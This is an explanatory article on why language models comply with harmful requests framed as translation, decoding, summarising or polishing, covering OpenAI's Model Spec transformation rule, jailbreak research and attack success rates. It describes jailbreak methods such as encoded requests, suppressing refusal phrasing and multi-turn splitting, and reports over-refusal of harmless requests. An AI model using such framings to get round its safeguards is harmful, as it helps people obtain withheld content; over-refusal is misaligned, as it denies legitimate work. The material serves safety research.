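# Harmful requests framed as translation, decoding or other text processing: why language models comply and whether safety checks notice

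## Transformation requests and how models are meant to handle them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build chat assistants on these models, and people often use the assistants for ordinary text processing, such as translating an email into Spanish, shortening a report or correcting the grammar of a cover letter. These are transformation requests, in which the user provides a text and asks the model to change its form. Each request consists of the supplied material, which is the text itself, and a separate instruction for what the model should do with it.

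Developers also train their assistants to decline some requests, such as those for detailed directions for making a weapon. The two kinds of training can conflict when a model is asked to process harmful text. It may refuse a harmful question but comply when the same words arrive as text to translate, summarise or decode. This compliance is sometimes a mistake, but sometimes developers intend it, because moderators, court translators and many others have to work with unpleasant texts. Telling the two cases apart takes some knowledge of how a model learns to refuse and what developers want it to do with text the user already has.

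### How a chat model learns to follow instructions and to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a very large body of text, much of it from the web, through the model. They adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, including its command of languages. The data includes bilingual pages, computer code and forum posts about ciphers, so the model picks up some ability to translate and decode without anyone setting out to teach it. A pretrained model continues text, so if it is given a question, it may answer or may add five more questions, as if completing an exam paper.

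Instruction training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers collect prompts with good responses, often written or ranked by people, and train the model to respond in the same way. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Translation, summarising and rewriting are common tasks in this training, and the model acquires a strong habit of responding to "translate the following" with a complete and faithful translation of whatever follows.

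Safety training teaches a model to decline or redirect harmful requests. The methods are much the same as before, but the examples now pair harmful prompts with refusals or safe partial answers. Developers also have to include harmless prompts that look alarming, such as how to kill a stuck process on a computer. Without them, the model starts declining legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal.

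Refusing is therefore a learned response that competes with others, including the tendency to finish the task. Some recent models learn to reason through a written safety policy before they answer, a technique OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. That reasoning is also learned, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such techniques as helpful but incomplete.

Most commercial products add safeguards outside the model. An input filter screens what goes into the model, and an output filter screens what comes out. Either can stop an exchange that the model itself would have allowed. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists tools including classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, human review and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with the fingerprints of known material. Under OpenAI's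 *Usage policies*, a person who circumvents the company's safeguards may lose access to its systems. Because of these safeguards, testing a bare model measures something different from testing a finished product.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to give help it was trained to withhold. Microsoft, which sells access to language models with its own filters attached, has a similar category called "user prompt attacks". These are prompts designed to provoke behaviour that the model was trained to avoid, or to break the rules in the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Microsoft distinguishes them from indirect attacks, in which a third party hides instructions in a document that the system will later process. Supplied material can carry either kind of attack. The user is usually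 a victim of an indirect attack and doesn't know what the document contains, whereas a user who frames a jailbreak as translation or decoding chose the text and wants the result.

The usual measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive harmful help:

attack success rate = harmful requests that received harmful help ÷ all harmful requests tested

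If a researcher sends 200 harmful requests and 30 get harmful help, the rate is 15%. That figure depends on how many attempts each request gets and on what a person, or another model acting as a judge, counts as harmful help. To measure the effect of a disguise such as a cipher, the researcher also needs to send the same requests in plain language. Suppose 40% of the enciphered requests succeed. If only 5% of the plain versions succeed, the cipher has made a large difference, but if 38% do, the model was already permissive without it.

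### When a sentence is an instruction and when it is material

The same sentence can be an instruction in one prompt and material to work on in another. If a user sends only "List three fruits that grow in cold climates.", a good response would name apples, pears and plums. If the user puts "Translate into French:" in front of it, the right response is "Citez trois fruits qui poussent dans les climats froids", and naming fruits would be an error. If the user instead puts "How many words are in this sentence?" in front, the right response is eight.

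People rely on conventions such as colons, quotation marks and the look of a pasted block to tell whether text is an instruction or material to work on. A language model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, including the quotation marks and the markers that separate speakers, and has to learn from training what those marks imply. Nothing about this format forces the model to treat instructions and material differently.

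OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, gives quoted text, file attachments and the output of software tools no authority by default. If such text contains instructions, the model should treat them as information. In one example, a developer asks whether a blog comment is likely to be spam. The comment promotes a cryptocurrency and includes a line telling language models that it is definitely not spam, but the correct answer is still yes. OpenAI concedes that when a developer supplies such text without clear formatting, it can be extremely difficult for a model to tell the inserted instructions from the developer's own. When a user pastes in text with no visible boundary, the model should make its best effort to infer one.

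A user can override this default by saying, outside the quotation, that the model should follow the instructions in the quoted text. Those instructions then carry some of the user's authority, but no more than the user has. The model should still refuse a quoted request if it should refuse the same request from the user directly.

### A worked example with a simple cipher

A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another according to a fixed rule. One of the oldest rules moves every letter three places along the alphabet, so that T becomes W, h becomes k and e becomes h. "The" turns into "Wkh", and the sentence "The sun rises in the east" turns into:

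> Wkh vxq ulvhv lq wkh hdvw

Suppose a user pastes in a line of text with each letter shifted forward three places and asks the model to decode it. The model shifts each letter back and returns "The sun rises in the east." This is a transform-only request, meaning one where the whole answer is the supplied material in another form.

In a decode-and-answer request, the decoded text is itself an instruction that the model is expected to carry out. For example, a user might paste in "Zkhuh grhv wkh vxq ulvh?" and ask the model to decode it and reply to it. The line reads "Where does the sun rise?", and the reply is "In the east." The model supplied the word "east" from its own knowledge, because the user's message didn't contain it, even in enciphered form.

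Both requests involve the same cipher and almost the same subject, but they can fail in different ways. With a transform-only request, the model may misread a letter. It may add something that was not in the line, even if it is true, as in "The sun rises in the east because the Earth turns". If the enciphered text is a question, the model may answer it when the user wanted only the decoded wording. It may also refuse a harmless request because ciphers look suspicious. When the supplied material is harmful, a faithful result returns what the user had already provided, and researchers dispute whether that counts as a safety failure. It is more clearly a safety failure when the model fills gaps or adds detail.

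A decode-and-answer request calls for new content. A harmful one succeeds only if the model decodes the disguised text well enough to know what is being requested, and then gives help it would have withheld from a plain request. If either step fails, the response is harmless. The attack success rate therefore doesn't distinguish a model that garbles the cipher and replies with nonsense from one that decodes the request correctly, recognises it and declines. Only the second result reflects judgement, and the first model may no longer appear safe once a more capable version can read the cipher, so a careful test checks separately whether the model could decode the text.

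### What OpenAI's Model Spec permits

Under OpenAI's rule on transformations, whether a model may transform content depends on how that content is classified. The classification described below follows the wording of the Model Spec dated 27 October 2025, but it predates that edition. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 edition, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, listed a prohibited class of content that OpenAI did not allow models to transform and a restricted class that it did.

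| Class | What OpenAI puts in it | May the model write it afresh? | May the model transform the user's own text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never | Never |
| Restricted | For example, information hazards and sensitive personal data | No, whatever the context | Yes, within limits |
| Sensitive | For example, erotica and gore | Only in suitable contexts, such as medicine or history | Yes, within limits |

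The document defines an information hazard as knowledge that could help someone do harm, especially detailed, actionable steps. OpenAI's example is a drug recipe with exact quantities, temperatures and times. The model should not provide that recipe, even for a historical or educational purpose, but if a user pastes in restricted text, the model should normally translate, paraphrase, summarize, classify, encode or reformat it, or correct its grammar, as asked. The rule has root authority, the highest level in the document, so neither users nor developers building on the model can override it.

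When a model transforms text, its output may draw only on the user's own input, and the user has to include the content directly. A link, a title or a reference to a document does not count, because the model would then be fetching the harmful text itself. The model should not invent missing parts, refine dangerous details, or clarify or correct instructions intended for harmful or illicit activities.

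This last limit is in tension with the permission to improve grammar. If an Italian bread recipe gave the oven temperature as 20 degrees, an obvious slip for 200, many translators would correct it, and a cook would thank them. The same correction in a harmful set of instructions would turn a text that does not work into one that does. Correcting a misspelt word is safe enough in most texts, unlike correcting a wrong quantity, but many changes fall between the two. A translator has to choose a meaning for an ambiguous phrase, and a summariser has to decide which steps matter and how to order them. OpenAI's principle is clear about additions, but the model still has to judge when clearer wording has become better guidance.

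Permission to transform content does not override policies on other matters. It also covers only information, not actions. An assistant with access to a company's computers would not be allowed to delete a colleague's files on the ground that it was "translating" the user's note into commands.

A separate clause deals with disguised output. OpenAI treats disallowed content that the model writes backwards, in cipher or in another language as equivalent to the same content in plain form. This is consistent with the permission to encode and translate if the test is who supplied the content. The model may transform what the user provides, within the limits above, but anything it generates itself is subject to the ordinary rules in whatever form it appears. The permission therefore doesn't cover a request to decode a harmful question and answer it, even when the user wants the answer in cipher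 too.

### Why the permission exists and whom it protects

One of OpenAI's two main reasons for the permission is that a person who already has a text gains little further ability to do harm from a new version of it, particularly as other tools can encode, format, spell-check and translate without advanced AI. This argument is weaker for summarising, which OpenAI permits but does not list among the tasks that simpler tools do well. Condensing a long technical document is much harder than checking its spelling. A person may also be unable to use a text they already have because it is in a language they cannot read.

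The other reason is legitimate use. OpenAI gives content moderation and annotation as examples. A moderator may need to know what a threatening message in Turkish means before deciding whether to remove it. An annotator labels examples of abuse so that engineers can train a filter to catch it, and a model that refuses to process abusive text can't help with that. The same reasoning applies to uses that OpenAI does not list. A journalist has to understand an extremist group's leaflet before reporting on it. A court may need an exact translation of a defendant's messages, because softening the threats would mislead the judge. Researchers who study propaganda sort thousands of hateful posts by theme. A language learner may want to know how rude an insult in a film is.

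OpenAI's examples for the rule are milder than any of these. In one, a user asks for a German translation of a question about whether cannabis is legal locally and where to get it. The model should translate the question, and refusing would break the rule. In another, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet with just names, class years and phone numbers. The model should comply, although it should not provide private phone numbers from its own knowledge or from a search. Both examples show how the rule guards against over-refusal, but they don't cover harder cases, such as requests to polish dangerous instructions.

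OpenAI wants its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and it accepts that this allows some misuse. It acknowledges that a model will sometimes provide in one framing what it would refuse in another. For example, a model should tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for, although a thief could use the answer, but it should not help a person who asks how to get away with shoplifting. OpenAI regards the thief's use of the shopkeeper's answer as human misuse, not model misbehaviour. On this view, some sensitivity to framing is deliberate, and a change in a model's answer when a request is reworded does not by itself show a fault.

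OpenAI relies partly on the surrounding system to handle transformation requests, and that system may block particular requests or watch for unusual activity. OpenAI's reason is that a model often lacks the context to judge. A single request to translate a violent message looks the same whether it comes from a moderator or from someone who means to send it. The account's history might distinguish the two, but the model may not have access to it.

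### Other developers and later revisions

A filter can follow a different policy from the model behind it. An older version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, from 2024, listed requests for encoded output as a possible form of prompt attack, whereas OpenAI lists encoding as something a model should do to a user's text. The two are compatible in principle, since Microsoft was describing attempts to get round a system's rules, but a filter that reacts to the encoding alone would also block innocent requests.

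Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models and a usage policy for its customers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. The comparison is about the companies' general approaches and does not address specific clauses on translation or decoding. A model guided mainly by character would presumably have to weigh the user's likely purpose and the possible harm in each case, whereas OpenAI's model can start from a written permission.

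OpenAI has revised its Model Spec since October 2025. It added principles for users under 18 that December (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025), and on 29 October 2026 it reorganised the whole text around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026). The foundation is now faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should grasp what people actually want and not simply follow their instructions word for word. Mowshowitz judges the new edition similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and finds the ranking of instructions by source fundamentally unchanged. That judgment covers the document as a whole, so the wording on transformations may still have changed.

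The new emphasis on intent gives a model more reason to notice that a decoding exercise is really a request for dangerous help, but it could also lead the model to suspect journalists and language learners. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the new edition, OpenAI recognises a similar tension, though not in the context of translation. It warns against purely literal obedience and also against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants.

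All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for a point zero to three months ahead of its current models, and it gives several reasons why those models fall short. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach something contrary to it. Training also cannot cover every situation that arises in real use, and a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. These last two reasons apply especially to disguised requests. For instance, a model might learn to refuse harmful questions partly from their wording in plain English. A cipher removes that wording, but the model can still decode the request. This is an example of mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training does not cover.

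## Why safety training does not reach every task and format

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations for why jailbreaks work on safety-trained models. One is mismatched generalization. The other is competing objectives, a conflict between what safety training rewards and what the rest of a model's training rewards. Both attribute the problem to how developers train models rather than to any particular prompt, and researchers still rely on them three years later.

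### Competing objectives

The stages of a chat model's training favor the same response to most prompts. But when a request is harmful, the model's tendencies to continue the text and do what the user asked conflict with its tendency to decline, and the reply depends on which is stronger for that prompt.

Suppose a user pastes in a burglar's manual and asks for a three-sentence summary. Instruction training contains many requests for summaries, nearly all followed by a complete summary. The manual's subject makes a refusal more likely, but the learned tendency to summarise may still be stronger. Each token depends on those before it, so the first few words strongly affect the rest of the response. Summaries in the pretraining data rarely turn into refusals, so after an opening such as "The document describes", the model is very likely to finish the summary.

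Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by adding constraints on the reply's wording that made the usual refusals awkward. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful help on 25% of their requests with those constraints and 3% without them. When they reversed the constraints, so that apologies were welcome, the figure fell to zero, which suggests that a longer and odder prompt was not enough to produce the effect.

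### Mismatched generalization

A model can also comply without any such conflict. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that no safety example exercised. A harmful question in cipher looks nothing like the prompts the model learned to refuse, so the model decodes it and answers it like any other question.

The task is the unfamiliar part of a translation request. The text may be in plain English and share many words with harmful questions, but those words appear in a document that comes with a harmless instruction. A model that has learned to refuse people who ask how to break into a house may not have learned how to handle a document that explains it.

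The two causes can act together and can't be distinguished by refusal rate alone, but they need different fixes. Developers have to change the balance between objectives if the tendency to refuse is present but too weak, and extend safety training to the missing kind of input if that tendency never arises.

### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues used two sets of harmful requests. The first contained 32 requests, including all 16 examples from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 16 adapted from Anthropic's records of testers trying to provoke harmful replies. These were hard targets because the companies had used such examples to inform their safety training. The second set contained 317 requests that GPT-4 had generated and that both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused in plain form. The researchers did not look at this set until they had collected their data.

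They tried 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, and labelled the replies by hand as refusals, on-topic answers or unclear. An on-topic answer counted as harmful help even if it was inaccurate. The attack success rates on the 32 requests were as follows.

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3% | 0% |
| Encoded, with an encoded reply | 34% | 38% |
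| Most successful method for that model | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 methods worked | 100% | 100% |

The test on the 317 requests used only the three strongest methods. At least one of them worked on 96% of the requests to GPT-4 and 99% of those to Claude. Both models date from early 2023, so these percentages do not describe current models.

An unfamiliar input explains little of the effect by itself, because the rates were just 9% and 0% when only the request was encoded and the reply was in plain text. Wei and colleagues infer that what a model has already written of its answer also influences whether it refuses. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. That training protected the model against role-play attacks, but it also made the model refuse a harmless question in that form and left it open to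 the other methods.

### Why a larger model is not automatically safer

Wei and colleagues argued that neither problem would disappear as models grew. Competing objectives come from the training formula itself. In simplified form, the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, is:

training score = preference reward − β × drift from the starting model + γ × fit to pretraining text

The reward reflects what human raters preferred, and β and γ set the weight of the other two terms. Those terms help the model keep its abilities, but they also limit how far its behaviour can move from what it learned earlier. Using more data or a bigger network does not remove this trade-off.

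Scaling up a model can make mismatched generalization worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smallest model in the study, usually could not understand the encoded requests, so 91% of its replies were unclear and only 3% were harmful. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and 34% of its replies were harmful. It had become able to follow such requests before it had any matching tendency to refuse them.

Wei and colleagues concluded from this that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity. A filter that cannot read an encoding cannot flag a request written in it, and human labellers may struggle with disguised text too. The principle also applies to safety checks within the model itself. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes an example in which the o1 model, reasoning before it replied, decoded an enciphered request, recognised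 it as a request for help with wrongdoing and declined. Decoding the request probably helped the model refuse, because it put the request into the kind of language its safety rules describe. OpenAI says that its deliberative alignment training generalises strongly to unfamiliar safety situations, but its announcement gives no separate figure for that claim.

A model's release date is a poor guide to how it handles harmful material. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) paired 1,357 harmful texts with nine ordinary tasks. GPT-5.2 produced harmful output in 35.5% of cases, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. In Meta's Llama family the newer model did better, with 4.3% for Llama 3 and 8.7% for Llama 2. The higher rate for GPT-5.2 could reflect a gap in safety training or deliberate permission,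 because under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should translate or polish many texts that they should refuse to write.

### What the safety data contains

Companies rarely publish their safety data, so claims about its gaps are hard to check. One public collection is hh-rlhf, a set of conversations from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Chu and colleagues read 500 samples and found none that resembled a translation task with harmful material. If the sample was random, the true share is probably below 0.6%, but the full collection has more than 100,000 conversations, so it could still contain several hundred examples. It dates from 2022 and isn't evidence of what OpenAI or Google used for their recent models.

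Chu and colleagues add that safety training mostly aims to suppress harmful content from a model's own knowledge, with little focus on content the user supplies. In one experiment, they gave models 94 hateful texts and asked for posts about a fictional character. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful posts was 32 percentage points higher when it was limited to the supplied text than when it could also use its own knowledge. Llama 2 and Llama 3 wrote no harmful posts in either condition.

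In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that an imbalance in training data weakens safety. Instruction training includes many natural language processing (NLP) tasks, such as summarising and translation, often with long documents, whereas safety training consists mainly of short questions. They therefore expected models to comply with harmful requests more often in NLP tasks, and more often with long documents than with short ones.

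To check, Fu and colleagues gave Llama 2 models thousands of harmful documents with harmless instructions and counted how often the models did the task. For most tasks, the models did so most often with the longest documents, as predicted. The exceptions were correcting capital letters and predicting the next sentence, which the researchers think may be rare in instruction training.

Compliance varied by task. On 1,000 long documents, the smaller Llama 2 model agreed to summarise 34% but to translate only 8%. Google's Gemini summarised 28 of 100 documents and translated 4. Llama 2 engaged with 32% of documents that came with no instruction, so asking for a translation made it more likely to refuse. A shortage of safety examples can't explain these results by itself, because safety training that covered only questions should have left translation about as exposed as summarising.

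Chu and colleagues later found the reverse, that translation was the most vulnerable of the nine tasks they tested. The two studies used different documents, mostly different models and different measures. Fu and colleagues looked for standard refusal phrases, while Chu and colleagues ran the output through a harm classifier. The order of risk among text tasks may not be fixed.

Changing the training data gives a more direct test. In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained two small Llama models on 20,000 harmless examples plus a varying number of refusals to process harmful documents. In each run, all the refusals came from one task, and the researchers tested the model on the other four. With 10 refusals to summarise, Llama 2 still processed 93.5% of harmful documents in the other tasks. This fell to 38% with 500 refusals but rose to about 46% with 2,000.

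A few hundred examples therefore made a large difference, which supports the idea of a data gap. The refusals also carried over to tasks not included in the examples, so safety training is not confined to the format it uses. However, the original Llama model also refused about 80% of requests involving ordinary news articles at the setting that best protected it, so it may have learned partly to refuse documents whatever their content.

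### Tests that keep the meaning constant

Another kind of test changes the form of a request but not its meaning. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) set the demanding standard that a safe response to one version should guarantee a safe response to every equivalent version. In one comparison, they sent the same text either as a single message or spread over several turns. The average attack success rate was similar, at 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% over several turns, but there were large differences between individual requests. For Claude 3 Opus, 42% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8% only in a single message.

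Their results for languages fit the theory less well. English makes up 43% of Common Crawl, a web collection widely used in pretraining, while Welsh makes up 0.012% and Tamil 0.047%. GPT-4o gave harmful help on 10% of English requests, 24% of Welsh ones and 8% of Tamil ones. Two Gemini 1.5 models gave harmful help on 2% to 3% of English requests and on none in Welsh or Tamil. This counts against a simple rule that rarer formats are less safe, unless Gemini failed to understand the requests. Refusals and failures to understand both scored zero, and across all the models tested, the models correctly understood only 45% of the written Welsh and Tamil instructions.

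Safety training can also generalize further than a model's abilities. In the same study, a Claude Sonnet model refused 69% of harmless requests in unusual image formats. Broomfield and colleagues suggest that ciphers are probably more common in safety training than in pretraining, so a model learns to treat them as suspicious before it learns what else people use them for. A student practising codes could then have a harmless request refused, which is the opposite of the problem Wei and colleagues described.

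Newer systems are still safer on some tasks than on others. *aiXamine* (2026) reports a 47-point gap within its jailbreak tests and compares current safety training to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does poorly on new ones. In *UniSAFE* (2026), which tested models that handle both text and images, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 produced more unsafe output on newer kinds of image task than when a user described a picture to create. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, also interpret their results as support for mismatched generalization, but they tested only one model on 70 prompts. They also combined several techniques, so competing objectives could explain the results as well. All three studies are consistent with gaps in the models' safety data, but that data is private and none of the studies shows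 that the gaps exist.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models and found that post-training (the stages after pretraining) and distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may systematically weaken safety. This is some of the recent evidence for competing objectives, because safety would decline if training for usefulness displaced refusals. A model might also stop refusing because its later training contained few safety examples, which would be closer to a data gap.

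In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) present evidence that models do have the relevant knowledge. They gave models unfamiliar jailbreaks, drew several answers to each and kept the best. Safety improved significantly as the number of answers grew, so the models could respond safely but did not do so consistently. They attribute this to superficial shortcuts learned in refusal training. On this view, a model may have the knowledge to identify a decoded question as dangerous and still answer it, because the cue it learned to refuse on is absent.

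### What the theory predicts and what would count against it

Mismatched generalization is an easy explanation to give after the fact. As long as developers keep their safety data secret, anyone can attribute a surprising failure to a gap in training and a surprising success to good coverage. To test the explanation fairly, a researcher would have to know what the training covered and predict the result in advance.

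*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) gives such a prediction a mathematical form. It analyses training on trick questions and treats a new framing as a shift in the model's internal features. An angle α measures how much of that shift lies within the variation covered by the training, from 0° (all of it) to 90° (none of it). Under the paper's assumptions, safety should carry over when α is small. When α is large, safety may still carry over, but the training does not guarantee it. Frequent failures on well-covered framings would therefore be stronger evidence against the theory than success on an uncovered one.

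Some evidence suggests that safety need not lag behind ability. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), researchers trained AI agents, which act through software tools, to stay within their permissions. The safe behaviour carried over to new wordings, to a setting with different documents and tools, and to a type of permission not used in training. The agents also kept using the permissions they had. But the meaning of the permissions and the basic workings of the task stayed the same when the setting changed, whereas a translation request puts harmful text into a different task.

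Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, offer a reason why that kind of change may be harder. Their argument uses the Lipschitz constant of a function f, which is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input:

Lip(f) = sup ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ÷ ‖x₁ − x₂‖, taken over all pairs of different inputs

A function that can change abruptly is generally harder to learn from examples. For a simple control problem, Slutzky and colleagues proved that in many cases the best way to act can change more abruptly from one task to another once safety requirements apply. They then trained a simulated quadcopter and a language-model agent that works with customer records to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. Both teachers were similarly easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably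 harder to copy on new tasks.

Translation offers an informal parallel. If one paragraph of a long document changes, only that paragraph of a faithful translation changes. But if the new paragraph explains how to make a weapon, the safe response may change from a complete translation to a refusal. Slutzky and colleagues studied agents, not refusals of this kind, but if their result extends to refusals, safety training would need more examples than training in the ability it governs.

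The strongest evidence against the data-gap explanation would come from a model whose public training data included refusals to process harmful documents across all the common text tasks. If that model understood a new request of the same kind and still complied as often as it did before those refusals were added, missing examples could not be the reason, and competing objectives would be a more likely cause. The competing-objectives explanation would lose support if researchers varied the amount of training for usefulness, kept the safety data fixed and saw no change in refusals.

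## Translating, summarising and polishing harmful material

If safety training concentrates on harmful questions, a model should be more likely to translate a harmful text than to write one. Chu and colleagues tested this with nine tasks that depend to different degrees on text the user supplies, and their results broadly fit this prediction. It is less clear how much of the harmful output is a fault, because Chu and colleagues count an exact translation of a harmful text as a failure, while OpenAI's rule on transformations would often allow it.

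### The texts, the tasks and the labels

Chu and colleagues wanted texts that the tested models had not seen in training, so they had an uncensored model, trained to comply with every request, write them. They took ten categories of harm from OpenAI's moderation policy, including harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and left out sexual content involving minors. The uncensored model wrote questions in each category. Two people removed near-duplicates and nonsense, leaving 50 questions per category, and the model then wrote five answers to each. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automated classifier for harmful text, flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers. These became the supplied material, with an average length of about 311 tokens. Two people read 400 of them and, after discussing their disagreements, judged all 400 harmful.

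Machine-written texts may differ from what people paste into a chatbot. To test this, Chu and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful posts from the forum 4chan and compared 184 originals with their rewrites. On average, GPT-5.2 produced harmful output on 3.27 of the nine tasks for an original post and 3.20 for a rewritten one, and the gaps for the other models were similarly small. The machine-written style therefore made little difference. However, the rewrites kept the subject matter of real posts, whereas the uncensored model invented the texts in the main set, so the comparison doesn't show whether invented subject matter affects the results. Chu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute rates and say they weren't trying to estimate how often models produce harmful output in real use.

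The paper's opening example is a document on building nuclear weapons, but none of the ten categories of texts is about weapons. Only one category, self-harm instructions, specifically covers directions for doing something. The others cover abuse, threats, erotica, descriptions of violence, and statements about self-harm.

Each model received each text nine times, with a different task each time. Three tasks rely almost entirely on the supplied text: translating it into traditional Chinese, polishing it and summarising it. Extending the text, writing a story based on it and explaining it with examples also draw on the model's own knowledge. The last three tasks rely mainly on that knowledge. Two are to write posts about a fictional ethnic group, one in the text's style and one on its topic, and the third is to explain how to spread the text's ideas to the public.

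Chu and colleagues call all nine tasks harmless because, without the supplied text, none of them appears to break OpenAI's usage policy. That description fits translation better than some of the other tasks. For example, a request for posts about an ethnic group in the style of a hateful text is a request for new hate speech, even if the group is imaginary. Of the nine tasks, only translating, polishing and summarising are transform-only requests.

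With 1,357 texts and nine tasks, each model gave 12,213 responses. The Moderation API labelled every response as harmful or harmless, and Chu and colleagues calculated a rate for each task:

harmful response rate = texts that led to a harmful response ÷ all texts tested with that task

A rate of 0.5 for translation would mean that a model produced harmful output from about half of the texts. Two people labelled 600 of the responses as a check, and the API's labels matched theirs about 81% of the time. The remaining errors could distort comparisons between tasks if the API is less accurate on some than on others. Its accuracy might differ, for example, because it labelled Chinese text in the translation task and English text in most of the others.

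### Results by task

The table gives averages across the nine models. A small Mistral model scored groundedness, or how closely the harmful responses followed the supplied text, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).

| Task | Harmful response rate | Groundedness of harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.512 | 4.94 |
| Summarisation | 0.400 | 4.96 |
| Polishing | 0.319 | 4.94 |
| Explanation | 0.352 | 4.94 |
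| Story writing | 0.325 | 4.75 |
| Extension | 0.268 | 4.84 |
| Advice on spreading the ideas | 0.145 | 4.65 |
| Posts in the same style | 0.095 | 3.02 |
| Posts on the same topic | 0.071 | 3.19 |

The three tasks that depend most on the supplied text average 0.41, the mixed tasks 0.32 and the tasks that depend on the model's own knowledge 0.10. Not every task fits this order, since polishing has a lower rate than explanation. Individual models also vary widely. Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced harmful output from 95.6% of the texts when translating but only 0.4% when writing posts on the same topic.

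Part of this pattern follows from how the study defines harm. The Moderation API had already flagged every text, so it was likely to flag a faithful translation too. If a restaurant review contains a crude insult, an accurate French translation must include it, but a new post about restaurants need not. A model could therefore score well on topic writing by producing something bland, without detecting that the supplied text was harmful.

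A model that polishes an abusive rant by removing the abuse has done roughly what the user asked, but the API would probably label the result harmless. The harmful response rate can therefore differ from the share of requests that a model failed to refuse. The people who checked the labels also found replies between refusal and compliance, including some in which the model declined to translate the original but offered a more polite version that was still harmful.

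Chu and colleagues instead suggest that models check supplied text less closely than their own knowledge. Their best evidence is the experiment that limited models to the supplied hateful text when they wrote posts. The task was the same with and without that limit, and people labelled the responses, which avoids some of the problems with the main comparison. The harmful rate was higher with the limit, by 32 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 23 for Vicuna, 13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 9 for Google's Gemma. Groundedness scores confirm that the instructions changed where the content came from. GPT-4 Turbo's harmful posts scored 4.96 with the limit and 3.61 without it.

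The difference may also have another cause. A model that may use its own knowledge can soften a hateful text, contradict it or write about something else, while one that must keep to the text has fewer ways to produce a harmless post without refusing. The experiment shows that the restriction matters, but not how much of its effect comes from weaker scrutiny and how much from having fewer options. Weaker scrutiny probably plays some part, because harmful output fell sharply in a related test when Chu and colleagues told models to check the text first.

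Gemini 3 Pro is a clear exception to the pattern. Its rate was higher for writing posts in the same style (0.414) than for explaining the text (0.399) or extending it (0.332). Those posts averaged only 1.78 for groundedness, so most of their content did not come from the user, and a tendency to process supplied text without checking it cannot explain them.

### Results by model

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average rate, at 0.448, followed by Qwen3 at 0.438 and Vicuna at 0.432. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.389, GPT-5.2 0.355, GPT-4 Turbo 0.217, Gemma 0.118, Llama 2 0.087 and Llama 3 0.043. The figure for Llama 3 may be too high, because Chu and colleagues also report that each text led it to produce harmful output on an average of 0.178 tasks out of nine, or a rate of about 0.020. Llama 3 has the lowest rate with either figure.

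Six of the nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the averages by task mostly describe older systems. The three from late 2025 (Qwen3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) average 0.394, against 0.224 for the older six. The older group includes three small models from Google and Meta with very low rates, so this difference is not a clean measure of progress over time.

A low rate also doesn't prove good judgment, because every text in the study was harmful and a model that refused to process anything unpleasant would have scored perfectly. Chu and colleagues say over-refusal does not arise in their study because the texts are so severe, but a moderator might need any of them translated. The study also included no harmless texts, so it can't show whether Llama 3 would refuse those too.

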